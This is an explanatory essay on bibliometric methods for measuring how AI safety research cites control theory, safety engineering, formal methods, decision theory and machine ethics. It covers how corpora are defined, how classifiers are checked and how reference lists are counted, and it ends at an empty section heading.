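# Bibliometric evidence on how AI safety research cites older literatures

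## What the question is and what has been measured

AI safety research studies how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) include among its topics the alignment of advanced systems with human interests, the behaviour of models under hostile inputs, the interpretation of what happens inside them, tests for dangerous capabilities and, increasingly, governance. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues, set much of the early technical agenda, and most of the literature has appeared since 2021. In *Global Trends and Governance Insights in AI Safety*, Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan (2025) analysed 608 records from Scopus, a large commercial index of scholarly publications, and dated 82% of them to 2021 or later.

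Some of the problems in AI safety are much older than the term. Engineers were keeping dangerous machines within limits, and logicians were proving programs correct, decades before anyone wrote about AI safety. The question is whether AI safety researchers took over that earlier work, rediscovered it, or faced something it had never dealt with. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, offers one way to approach this question, because publications contain evidence of what researchers read and whom they work with. The plainest evidence is the reference, an entry in a paper's list of sources. A citation is the same link seen from the cited work.

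No published study appears to count how often AI safety papers cite control theory, safety engineering, formal methods, decision theory and machine ethics, the five fields most plausibly seen as ancestors of AI safety research (together, the older fields). Existing studies measure growth, shared vocabulary or co-authorship, but readers often take them as evidence of how much AI safety research draws on the older fields.

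### The five older fields

Control theory studies how to bring a changing system, such as an engine or an aircraft, to a desired state and hold it there, usually by measuring the error and feeding back a correction. Its mathematics goes back to James Clerk Maxwell's "On Governors" (1868), a study of the devices that regulate the speed of steam engines. England had more than 75,000 governors by then, according to the University of Illinois' *Feedback Control* lecture slides. Bissell's *History of automatic control* dates the rise of classical control theory to the Second World War and the years just after it. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics* (1948) applied the idea of feedback to biology and computing.

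*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the aim of safety engineering roughly as keeping a system acceptably safe even when some of its components fail. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) traces the field's frameworks to the 1940s and to military technology, where engineers listed the ways each part could fail and worked out the consequences. Two later books are good markers of this literature. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) argues that some systems are so complex and tightly coupled that accidents are bound to happen, and Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats an accident as a failure of control across a whole organisation.

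Formal methods are techniques for proving mathematically that a program or machine meets a precise specification. They took shape in the late 1960s, and C. A. R. Hoare's "An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming" (1969) gave rules for reasoning about what a program does. In the early 1980s, Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson introduced model checking, which automatically searches the states a system can reach. For a neural network, the goal is typically to prove that every input in some set X yields an output in some set Y.

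Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know what the outcome will be. Its modern form dates from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Both books argue that an agent with consistent preferences chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

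Machine ethics, the youngest of the five, is about building moral judgement into machines. It became a field in the 2000s. Its early works include "Artificial Morality" (2005), by Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach, and the collection *Machine Ethics* (2011), edited by Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson. At least one paper on an AI safety topic, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019), cites the first of these and a chapter of the second.

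Searching for citations to founding works is a crude way to detect an older field's influence, though, because hardly anyone who uses control theory today needs to cite Maxwell. *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (2025) gives predictive safety filters, which rely on model predictive control, as an example of control methods that already help keep certain AI systems safe. A search for citations to Maxwell and Wiener would probably miss the papers on these filters.

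The fields also overlap. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), Leveson's accident model represents a system as a hierarchy of controls, so a reference to her work could count as safety engineering or, arguably, as control theory. The problem is worse for machine ethics, because its border with AI safety itself is unclear. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024) lists "value alignment", a common term in AI safety, among the terms that researchers use interchangeably for putting ethical theories into machines. If a paper belongs to both fields, an AI safety paper that cites it is not citing outside its own field.

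### What the records can hold

A bibliographic record is a database entry for one publication. It normally gives the title, authors, their institutions, the year and the journal or conference, and often an abstract, keywords and the number of citations received. It may not include the list of references. Abstracts can also be missing. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) took part of its data from a computer science index that has no abstracts, and used three other services to supply them.

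Azmi and colleagues list the fields they analysed: title, citation count, citations per year, date, authorship, country, institution, topic and keywords. These fields show which AI safety papers are cited most, but not what those papers cite. Azmi and colleagues do report "less than 10% cross-referencing" between technical and governance work, but this figure appears in their discussion of a keyword map, and the methods they describe include no step that would produce it.

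Where reference lists are available, each entry shows only that a paper cited a work, not whether its authors read it, used it, disagreed with it or added it at a reviewer's request. Co-authorship data show that two people put their names to the same paper, but not what either had been reading. Both kinds of data also miss whatever happens outside the indexed literature. That is a serious gap for this field, whose researchers share ideas across several media for the sake of speed, as *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) observes.

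At least one paper has already confused co-authorship with citation. Roytburg and Miller built networks from co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within the same camp, safety or AI ethics, a pattern that network researchers call homophily. They did not use citations because they considered them noisy and an imperfect signal of intellectual reception. Yet *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes the work as a study of "citation patterns" that found "citation homophily". A reader who relied on that summary would wrongly believe that Roytburg and Miller had counted references between the two communities.

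### Resemblance, citation and borrowing

People in this debate conflate three questions: whether an AI safety paper resembles older work, whether it cites older work, and whether its authors borrowed from older work. Borrowing here means taking an idea, method or result from older work, directly or through intermediaries, with or without citing it.

Suppose a paper proposes a monitor for an AI agent that buys stock for a warehouse. The monitor compares the agent's spending with a target and cuts the agent's budget in proportion to the overshoot, which a control engineer would immediately recognise as proportional feedback. The table lists several ways the paper could have come about. In the last row, the monitor itself is also different.

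| How the paper came about | Resembles control theory | Cites it | Borrows from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors took the scheme from a control textbook and list the book | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They learned it from a blog post by a former control engineer and list no source | Yes | No | Yes |
| They worked it out alone and never looked at the control literature | Yes | No | No |
| They worked it out alone, then added the textbook because a reviewer mentioned it | Yes | Yes | No |
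| Their monitor takes a vote among three models instead, and the introduction mentions Wiener in passing | No | Yes | No |

A citation count treats a citation the same whether the authors learned from the cited textbook or added it to satisfy a reviewer. It misses papers whose authors took their whole idea from control theory through a blog post and cited no control theory. Borrowing that leaves no entry in the reference list is called uncited influence. A study of shared vocabulary would do no better, since papers with these different histories could have identical abstracts.

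Independent rediscovery is plausible, and control theory has a famous example. Maxwell could not fully work out the stability conditions for equations above the third degree. Edward Routh found the general criterion in 1876, and Adolf Hurwitz independently found an equivalent one in 1895, according to the University of Illinois slides. Someone who had only the two results might well have concluded that Hurwitz had learned from Routh.

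A continuity claim is a claim that AI safety research extends an older field. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) makes one based on a term map, a network that links words occurring in the same titles or abstracts. The map fell into four clusters, one of them about controlling agents under constraints in uncertain environments, and the paper infers from these clusters that AI safety is "a natural extension of traditional technological safety practices". The map does show that the topics are similar, but it would have looked much the same if every author in the cluster had worked without drawing on the older field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that the idea of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering is increasingly popular (they think the trend unfortunate), but its popularity isn't evidence that AI safety research grew out of safety engineering either.

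A novelty claim is the opposite claim, that a problem or method in AI safety had no real predecessor. Such claims are often implicit, because a paper presents an idea without mentioning anything earlier. *Alignment Gaps*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes this practice. Its example is a well-known proposal to have two AI systems debate a question before a human judge. The post says the proposal omits about two decades of research on formal argument between software agents. One commenter replied that a paper on human psychology need not cite work on mice, and the author answered that he was asking only for a quick keyword search. Neither of them establishes where the debate proposal came from, but the novelty claim doesn't depend on that. One sufficiently similar predecessor refutes the claim, even if nobody in AI safety had ever heard of the predecessor. A continuity claim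 about descent, and not just similarity, also requires some route by which the older idea reached the newer paper.

### The studies that exist

Some published analyses of the AI safety literature track its growth and content. For *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) had a language model classify the abstracts of 69,290 conference papers, and the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Other analyses compare vocabulary, including *AI Safety for Everyone* and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026). The latter covers 3,555 papers on safety and AI ethics, and its bibliometric analyses use titles and abstracts but not reference lists. Roytburg and Miller's paper studies co-authorship, as does *What holds AI safety together*, a smaller project on 200 hand-picked papers. The smaller project's authors considered citation analysis but dropped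 it, partly because they were studying collaboration and not influence. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, does use citations, but to sort publications into clusters. A pilot, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), checks a sample of alignment papers against standards drawn partly from safety engineering. It found independent verification in none of them, which is evidence about whether the papers follow such standards but doesn't show what their authors had read.

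Several of these studies use "ethics" to mean AI ethics, which is research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rather than machine ethics. AI ethics is a related field from the same period as AI safety, and a gap between the two is not evidence about machine ethics.

The missing count could use methods that researchers have already applied elsewhere. *We are Who We Cite* (2023) assigns the references of papers on natural language processing (the branch of AI that deals with human language) to academic fields, and finds that about 80% of citations in and out of the area stay within computer science. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) counts references by journal category, separately for neuroscience papers that use AI and those that do not. *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (Frank, Wang and colleagues,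 2019) covers AI as a whole, and finds that early researchers referred strongly to philosophy, geography and art, while modern ones refer most to mathematics and computer science. If AI safety papers cite few works of safety engineering, that might therefore be a habit they share with the rest of AI. Interpreting the number would require a baseline, the citation rate expected if the two fields had no special tie.

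### The order of judgement

A reader faced with a bibliometric argument about what AI safety owes to an older field can take it in this order.

1. Find out which papers the study treats as AI safety research (its AI safety corpus), and whether preprints and forum posts are among them.
2. Look for the reference lists. If the study counted references, check how it decided that a cited work belongs to control theory or decision theory, say.
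3. If it drew a map, establish what makes two items close: shared words, or shared references. The measure based on shared references is bibliographic coupling.
4. If it drew a network of people, read the result as a finding about collaboration, and ask what baseline the authors compared it with.
5. Take the older fields one at a time. A strong tie to formal methods would say nothing about decision theory.
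6. Ask whether the citations, or their absence, reflect borrowing. This usually means opening the papers and sometimes means asking the people who wrote them.
7. Only then return to the claim. For continuity, look for a route of descent; for novelty, look for a predecessor, cited or not.

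## Choosing which papers count as AI safety

Counts of the AI safety literature differ about twentyfold. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at CSET, puts it at about 45,000 articles between 2018 and 2023. Silva and Oduro counted 2,182 papers for 2020 to 2025. Part of the gap arises because ETO's count covers most of the English-language literature while Silva and Oduro's covers ten conferences, and the rest comes from different definitions of AI safety.

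This disagreement can affect which older literatures a citation study finds. Safe reinforcement learning, for example, limits what an agent may do while it learns by trial and error from rewards. Control theory is an obvious source for such limits, so a corpus with many of these papers will probably contain plenty of references to it. If the compilers accept only papers that state a concern with very advanced AI, the corpus loses most of those references, along with much of the work on verifying neural networks.

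Researchers build a corpus in four main ways. They search a database for keywords, take papers from a fixed list of venues, pick papers by hand, or have a machine classify titles and abstracts. Most corpora combine these methods.

### Keyword searches

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, made one of the earlier attempts to choose which papers count as AI safety, covering publications from 1985 to 2019. They wrote a query for each topic and adjusted it on Scopus until its purity, the proportion of sampled results that were relevant, reached about 90%. They then ran the same queries on Web of Science and Google Scholar. They left out verifiability because they never found a query with good enough results, so the topic through which formal methods papers would most naturally have entered the corpus was gone before the counting began.

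Purity is the share of a search's results that are relevant. A query that returns 100 papers, 90 of them relevant, passes the purity test even if it misses another 900 relevant papers that use different words. Topics with distinctive vocabulary, such as "adversarial examples", are easy to search for with high purity. Verification is hard to search for this way, presumably because people across computing use the word for many other things.

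The wording of the queries also favoured an older field, machine ethics, whose name was a search term in the query for AI ethics. To count as value alignment, a paper had to contain the words "ethics" and "artificial" and one of two alignment phrases, so an alignment paper that discussed only reward functions might not qualify. No query included the name of control theory or formal methods. The query for safe exploration required the abbreviation "AI", which a control engineer writing about the same problem might never use.

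The search method used by Juric and colleagues makes their corpus unreliable for some citation counts. For every topic except privacy, they searched all fields of each record, which in Scopus include the reference list. A paper could therefore be included because it cited something with "machine ethics" in the title, so a count of how often the corpus cites machine ethics would partly reflect the search query.

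The resulting corpus was also much broader than its name suggests. The keyword "machine learning" appears 3,052 times and "fuzzy systems" 929 times, and the journal with the most technical papers was *Expert Systems with Applications*. Juric and colleagues acknowledge that they did not read all the papers and that their queries may overcount or undercount.

In 2022, CSET tried to solve the vocabulary problem by combining keywords with citations. Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya started with a map that groups publications into clusters according to who cites whom. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of their keywords and at least half were about AI. After reading titles and then samples of abstracts, they kept eight clusters with 15,197 papers. A paper in one of these clusters counted even if it contained none of the keywords. The keywords included "fail-safe",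 "graceful degradation" and "safety margin", all phrases from safety engineering. One of the eight clusters held 781 papers largely about testing and verifying machine learning systems, so this method captured verification research that the 2020 queries had missed.

Selecting papers by citation cluster is somewhat circular. Papers that cite one another heavily form a cluster, so a later finding that AI safety papers mostly cite one another would partly repeat the selection. Oddly, the eight clusters also left out the influential "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". It was in a ninth cluster, on AI risks and futures, which CSET described separately in an appendix.

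### Hand-picked lists and the test of motive

People choosing papers by hand can judge them by purpose instead of vocabulary. The compilers of a bibliographic database released in 2020 did this for research on transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. They included a paper only if it was motivated by the challenge of making transformative AI go well, and left it out if it would probably have been written without that concern. They aimed for near-complete coverage of formal research from 17 organisations with a safety focus, about 360 items from 2016 to 2020, and added about 570 others less systematically.

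This rule treats the older fields very unequally. The compilers generally excluded work on autonomous vehicle safety but generally included work on the foundations of decision theory for artificial general intelligence. They listed verification as a technical safety topic, but included a verification paper only if the work had the right motivation.

A commenter who had co-written some of the early work on verifying neural networks objected that the database contained one of his papers but not two closely related ones from another research group. The compiler who answered added the missing papers, but expected to drop them at the next review, along with most of the similar papers from DeepMind, because their motivation was too near-term. The commenter suspected that if a few researchers at MIRI, a small institute devoted to AI safety, had worked on verification and had little influence on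 academic researchers, their papers would have met the criterion, while the papers that had actually opened up the subject did not. The compiler granted that this was possible, since MIRI would spell out the connection to transformative AI and a non-expert could see it more easily, but would rather resolve such an inconsistency by excluding the MIRI papers too.

The motive test is defensible for the database's main purposes, which are helping donors assess safety organisations and helping researchers find one another's work, and the compilers were doing it as a side project. It is close to disqualifying for a study of borrowing, because a paper that continues an older field's programme is the sort its authors might have written anyway. The test therefore removes much of the evidence for continuity before any citations are counted, and a low citation rate to formal methods in this corpus would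 be very weak evidence that AI safety borrows little from that field.

The commenter also worried that judging motive would lead compilers to rely on an organisation's brand. Later figures suggest that a list built around organisations has become less representative. Among papers at three large machine learning conferences, 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

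Newer hand-picked lists have their own biases. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) says it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that researchers can already write a paper about.

### Venue lists and machine classifiers

A venue list looks more neutral because nobody has to judge each paper before it enters the pool. The figures above for organisations come from a tracker released in 2026, which covers all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026, except for NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet happened. A language model classified each paper into one of four classes from its title and abstract. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety, with the share rising from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

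The tracker also sorts safety papers into 17 subdomains:

| Subdomain | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 286 |
| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 |
| Agent foundations | 27 |
| Control | 9 |
| The other nine | 231 |

"Control" is misleading here because in AI safety it usually means keeping an untrusted model in check, not control theory. Agent foundations, the theoretical study of what an ideal reasoner would do, is the subdomain closest to decision theory. No subdomain is named for verification, safe reinforcement learning or safety engineering. Papers on those topics might be under other labels, but a reader couldn't use the categories to find them. The makers also didn't count references, though they mention citation networks as possible future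 work.

Venue lists can also produce findings that mostly reflect which venues were included. Silva and Oduro report that 97.1% of their safety papers appeared at conferences on machine learning or language processing, and only 63 papers at the three ethics conferences. But the machine learning and language conferences supplied 97.5% of all the papers they examined, so safety papers were spread across the two kinds of venue almost exactly as papers in general were. The 97.1% is informative when compared with the figure for ethics papers (65.8%), but it can't show that AI safety researchers avoid engineering journals, because the pool contained none. Control engineers and safety engineers largely publish in venues that none of these lists include.

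Silva and Oduro chose a deliberately narrow definition of AI safety, centred on highly capable systems and on dangers such as misuse and loss of control. They put robustness in narrow vision models into a separate reliability class. They then compared their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, whose 6,442-paper corpus uses a broader definition of safety. Of the 1,882 matched papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, 27.3% counted as safety under the narrow definition, 31.0% as reliability, 32.1% as general machine learning and 9.6% as ethics. Silva and Oduro place verification in the reliability class and give conservative reinforcement learning as an example of work they classed as general machine learning. Both are areas where one would look for citations to formal methods and control theory.

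The definition of AI safety can change which papers are in a corpus without much changing its growth curve. In 2025 the safety share was 6.1% in the tracker and 6.4% for Silva and Oduro, and both used DeepSeek language models. Yet adversarial robustness makes up about 13% of the tracker's safety papers and 6% of theirs. The years and venues differ somewhat, so the definition may not explain all of this gap, but similar growth is a poor test of whether two corpora would show similar citation patterns.

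ETO defines AI safety research, roughly, as work focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. The definition covers robustness, monitoring and control, and the testing and verification of systems where people deploy them. It normally excludes research agendas and arguments about what AI ethics should say, though a method for making a system follow a specified ethical theory would probably count. Papers whose main contribution is to reframe a problem are less likely to qualify. The definition therefore clearly includes applied machine ethics but excludes most decision theory. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" might not qualify on a strict reading, because it is a research agenda.

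To apply the definition at scale, CSET staff labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO's team then wrote simple rules for guessing the label from keywords and other clues, such as publication year, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they marked a paper as relevant. The team used these rules to label a much larger set, trained a classifier on those rough labels, and ran it on the English-language AI articles in a collection of scholarly records. The collection contains over 280 million articles, according to ETO's *Documentation*, and is not public. The classifier sometimes gives false positives, and ETO asks readers to treat the totals as estimates. More recently, ETO counted 11,829 articles with American authors for 2019 to 2024. These made up 21% of the total, which implies roughly 56,000 articles overall.

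### The corpora side by side

The last two columns of this table are inferences from the inclusion rules, because nobody has counted how many references in these corpora are to each older field.

| Corpus | Papers | Period | Inclusion rule | Probably over-represented | Probably under-represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juric and colleagues | Over 3,000 | 1985–2019 | Topic queries tuned on Scopus | Machine ethics | Formal methods, control theory |
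| Transformative-AI database | About 360 in the core set | 2016–2020 | Safety organisation and motive | Decision theory | Formal methods, control theory, safety engineering |
| CSET | 15,197 | Up to 2021 | Keywords, then citation clusters | Safety engineering, formal methods | Decision theory |
| ETO | About 45,000 | 2018–2023 | Classifier, broad definition | Formal methods, control theory | Decision theory |
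| 2026 conference tracker | 2,328 | 2019–2026 | Three conferences, then a language model | None clearly | Control theory, safety engineering |
| Silva and Oduro | 2,182 | 2020–2025 | Ten conferences, then a language model, narrow definition | None clearly | Formal methods, control theory, safety engineering |

The two corpora that most readily include engineering papers are also the largest, partly because they include so much applied work. Even with every reference counted correctly, a reader could go some way toward showing that AI safety rests on the older engineering fields by choosing ETO's definition, or argue the opposite by choosing the motive test.

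### One pool of papers, two rules

To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a pool contains 100 papers with 40 references each, and someone has correctly identified which references are to control theory and which are to formal methods.

| Papers | References | To control theory | To formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 on aligning language models | 2,400 | 12 | 6 |
| 25 on safe reinforcement learning | 1,000 | 200 | 20 |
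| 15 on verifying neural networks | 600 | 18 | 150 |

The rule for which papers count as AI safety can change the result even when the papers and their references stay the same. A broad rule includes every paper about making AI systems behave safely. Control theory then receives 230 of 4,000 references (5.75%), and formal methods receives 176 (4.4%). A narrow rule includes only papers that state a concern with advanced AI. If only the 60 alignment papers do, control theory receives 12 of 2,400 references (0.5%), and formal methods receives 0.25%. The broad rule would support a headline about the field's deep roots in engineering, while the narrow rule would support one about a field that ignores neighbouring fields.

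A change in the mix of papers can also create a trend. Suppose that five years later the number of alignment papers has grown sixfold, to 360, while the other two groups have stayed the same size and citing habits have not changed. Under the broad rule, control theory now gets 290 of 16,000 references. Its share has dropped from 5.75% to 1.8%, although the number of references to it has gone up.

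Something like this has probably happened with decision theory. Silva and Oduro found that agent foundations fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025, and they write that it "almost disappeared". But the total number of safety papers rose from 34 to 1,282 over that period, so the number on agent foundations did not fall; it went from about 6 to about 8. A study of citations to decision theory across the whole corpus would very likely find a steep decline, which would accurately describe the average AI safety paper but not the people who work on agent foundations. Reporting the citation share separately for each kind of paper avoids this confusion, though some of the groups are very small.

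### Checks on a corpus

One database of nearly 4,000 papers began with about 350 that a language model found, partly from existing lists. Its maker then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and kept the roughly 3,000 that the model classified as AI safety with high confidence. He acknowledges that the starting papers bias the result. The bias is worse than usual for a citation study, because every added paper had to cite at least three AI safety papers. A verification paper that cited only the formal methods literature could not be added this way. Rebuilding the corpus from a different starting set, perhaps one chosen by people who work on verification, would show whether the citation shares hold and how much the two sets of papers overlap.

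A corpus can also miss work that never reached a journal or a main conference track. Silva and Oduro leave out workshops, journals and preprints. The tracker has similar gaps, which its makers consider important because a large part of safety work appears in preprints, reports and blog posts. In the 2020 database, formally published technical work from safety organisations fell from 73 papers in 2019 to 50 in 2020, but the total would have risen if blog posts had been counted too. Juric and colleagues add that ideas scattered over blogs and their comment threads are harder to share and easier to reinvent. If so, a corpus without forum posts is missing some of the places where rediscovery would be most common. Few corpora include such posts, though Kirchner and colleagues' collection has some from the Alignment Forum.

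Classifier error takes the most work to check. Silva and Oduro ran samples of their papers through a second model. The two models agreed 98% of the time on the first question, whether a paper was about safety or ethics at all. The second question was whether that concern was at least one of the paper's main goals, a milder version of the 2020 database's motive test. The models agreed on 85% of papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was only 0.46. Another measure, which is less affected when most papers fall into one category, gave 0.79. One of the two researchers judged the 34 disagreements on this question and agreed with the study's own model in 29. That is somewhat reassuring, but it can't reveal papers that both models got wrong. Such errors could matter because the question removed 990 of the 3,172 candidate safety papers, nearly a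 third.

Citation shares depend more on which papers a classifier misses than on how many. If it loses a tenth of the papers at random, the shares hardly change. If it loses only the 25 papers on safe reinforcement learning in the invented pool, control theory's share under the broad rule falls from 5.75% to 1%. A reader with access to the data can check for this kind of error by searching the rejected papers for an older field's vocabulary, such as "Lyapunov function" for control theory or "theorem prover" for formal methods, and reading a few dozen of the hits. Some of this is possible even for ETO's closed collection, since ETO's *Documentation* describes a version of its AI safety labels that works with OpenAlex, a free index of scholarly publications. If many of the rejected papers are about keeping AI systems safe, the definition or the classifier has already removed some of the borrowing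 that the study was meant to find.

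## Counting citations to an older field

Once a citation study has a corpus, it has to turn the reference lists into one figure for each older field. This mostly means extracting the references, merging duplicates, assigning each cited work to a field, and recording its age. Every step involves choices, and because these fields are so rarely cited, a few choices can double or halve the result.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a paper about accidents in machine learning systems, has 170 numbered references. The list is short enough to check by hand, and it shows the choices involved in counting citations to an older field.

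### From a reference list to a field

Software normally extracts references from a PDF or a publisher's file and looks for matching records in a database. This can fail even when the reference list is tidy. In this list, a title by Khani, Rinard and Liang is missing several words after the number 100, and a preprint on tuning robots safely has no year where the year should be. Another entry, apparently meant for Lehmann and Romano's textbook on statistical hypotheses, leads to a two-page item in the journal *Metrika*, probably a review of the book.

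The 170 references lead to at most 169 works, because Léon Bottou and colleagues' work on counterfactual reasoning appears twice, as a 2012 preprint and as a 2013 journal article. It is harder to decide whether Emmanouil Platanios's 2015 thesis duplicates a 2014 paper he wrote with two colleagues, which has the same title. A study of a whole corpus should merge duplicate records of a work but keep every paper's citation to it. If 50 AI safety papers cite Leveson's book, that is one work with 50 citations.

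The hard step is deciding which works belong to control theory or decision theory. Researchers can use a database's category for each journal, list the venues themselves, have a classifier label each work from its title and abstract, or start from a few undisputed works and add others closely linked to them by citation.

Journal categories and venue lists are easy to check, but they miss a lot of relevant work. Five of the 170 references are about control theory. Two appeared in *Automatica* and one in *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control*, which any sensible list would include. The list would miss the other two, an article in a robotics journal and Başar and Bernhard's book on H-infinity control, a method for designing controllers that withstand worst-case disturbances. Some venues also cover two fields. A paper proving properties of aircraft controllers appeared at the conference Hybrid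 Systems: Computation and Control, which could reasonably be classified as formal methods or control theory.

Counting by title words is less accurate. The word "control" occurs in seven of the 170 titles, but only one of those, Başar and Bernhard's book, is among the five. The other six include Paul Christiano's blog about AI alignment and a paper on a program that plays video games.

A classifier uses more than the title, but it is less reliable for rare fields. Suppose a corpus has 10,000 references, 100 of them to control theory. The classifier recognises 86 of the 100 and wrongly labels 198 of the other 9,900 (2%) as control theory. The study would report 284 references to control theory, or 2.8%, when the true share is 1%. The classifier would still label about 97.9% of all references correctly, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. Reading a sample of the works labelled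 "control theory" would reveal it quickly.

Seed works suit fields that have no venues of their own, but the result depends on the choice of seeds. Starting from Maxwell and Wiener would produce a different set of control theory works than starting from recent papers on model predictive control.

Some works belong to two fields. The robotics article by Steinhardt and Tedrake, for example, is about both verification and control. A study can count such a work once in each field, count it as half a work in each, or assign it only to its main field. With the first method, the fields' shares may add up to more than 100%.

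### What the databases lose

A citation database can link a reference to a cited work only if it has a record for that work. Journal articles and conference papers usually have one, but books, standards, technical reports and forum posts often have none, or several incomplete ones. In those cases, the reference stays as unmatched text or drops out of the data.

Citation databases miss references to some fields more than others. Safety engineers put much of what they know into books, accident reports and standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic systems that perform safety functions. Suppose a paper has 40 references, four of them to safety engineering: a book, a standard, an accident report and a journal article. If the database matches 32 of the 40, but only the article among those four, safety engineering's share falls from 10% to 3.1%. Researchers can guard against this by reporting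 how many references went unmatched and reading a sample of them.

Citation databases may miss forum posts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from very capable AI, cites a good deal of informal work. In the first part of its alphabetical reference list, from Abdar to Moore, four entries are labelled "Alignment Forum". Seven more, all by Christiano alone, give only a title and a year, and one of those is a comment on someone else's post. If an idea from control theory had reached AI safety through such a post, a database might contain neither the citation of the post nor the post's own sources.

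### Two reference lists, counted by hand

The table assigns references from both papers to the five older fields. It covers all 170 references in the 2016 paper and the 436 from Abdar to Moore in the 2025 paper. A work counts if its main problem or method belongs to an older field, even if it deals with neural networks. With only two papers, the counts illustrate the method but don't show how AI safety research as a whole cites older fields.

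| Older field | Amodei and colleagues | Shah and colleagues, Abdar to Moore |
|---|---|---|
| Control theory | Başar and Bernhard 2008; Basseville 1988; Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry 1999; Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin 2005; Steinhardt and Tedrake 2012 | Bajcsy and colleagues 2019 |
| Formal methods | Jeannin and colleagues 2015; Loos, Renshaw and Platzer 2013; Mitsch, Loos and Platzer 2012 | G. Anderson and colleagues 2020; C. Liu and colleagues 2021 |
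| Safety engineering | None | Leveson 2016 |
| Decision theory | Soares and Fallenstein 2015 | Milnor 1954 |
| Machine ethics | Weld and Etzioni 1994 | None |
| Total | 10 of 170 (5.9%) | 5 of 436 (1.1%) |

Several of these assignments are open to argument. Soares and Fallenstein's "Toward idealized decision theory" came from MIRI, so citing it is partly AI safety citing itself. A stricter rule that excluded it would leave no decision theory entries in the 2016 list. Weld and Etzioni proposed looking for ways to formalise Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm humans. Their paper appeared about a decade before machine ethics became a field, and a search for "machine ethics" would not find it.

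The empty cell for safety engineering is the most surprising, because the 2016 paper is about accidents. Amodei and colleagues remark that systems with unintended harmful results arise in almost every engineering discipline, but their only citation for this claim is a blog post by one of them.

The 2025 list shows how much the count depends on the method used to find citations. C. Liu and colleagues' survey of ways to verify neural networks appeared in a series on optimisation, and G. Anderson and colleagues' work on formally verified exploration appeared at a machine learning conference. Bajcsy and colleagues' paper on safe robot navigation is listed as a preprint, Leveson's work is a book, and Milnor's "Games against nature" is a book chapter. A search limited to the older fields' journals and conferences would miss all five. A database without books would omit Leveson and Milnor, the list's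 only works from safety engineering and decision theory.

Borderline cases affect the share even more, and the 2016 list has five. Three (Iyengar; Nilim and El Ghaoui; Wiesemann and colleagues) are on robust Markov decision processes, which apply worst-case reasoning to a standard model of sequential choice. The fourth, by Critch, is on cooperation between agents with limited computing power, and the fifth, by Werling and colleagues, uses Bayesian decision theory for machine learning. Including all five raises the share from 5.9% to 8.8%.

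The 2025 list has at least seven:

- Dalrymple and colleagues on AI with guaranteed safety, and Gross and colleagues on proofs of model performance (formal methods)
- Hall on organisational failure at NASA, and two works on trust in automation, by Lee and Moray and by Lee and See (safety engineering)
- Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people do choose, not how they should (decision theory)
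- Gamble and Gao on AI for industrial cooling (control theory)

Including these raises the share from 1.1% to 2.8%. Six more entries have "safety case" in their titles, by Balesni, Buhl, Clymer, Grosse, Irving and Korbak, most of them with colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The practice comes from safety engineering, but all six entries are recent works about AI. Counting them as safety engineering brings the total to 18 of 436, or 4.1%. Leaving them out means counting a borrowed practice as AI safety's own. Either rule is reasonable, but researchers have to state which one they used, because classification choices alone can move the share from 1.1% to 4.1%.

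A count of five fields also misses influences from outside them, such as computer security. Shah and colleagues say they took significant inspiration from that field for their plan to contain a misaligned system, which they treat as an untrusted insider.

### Share and expected share

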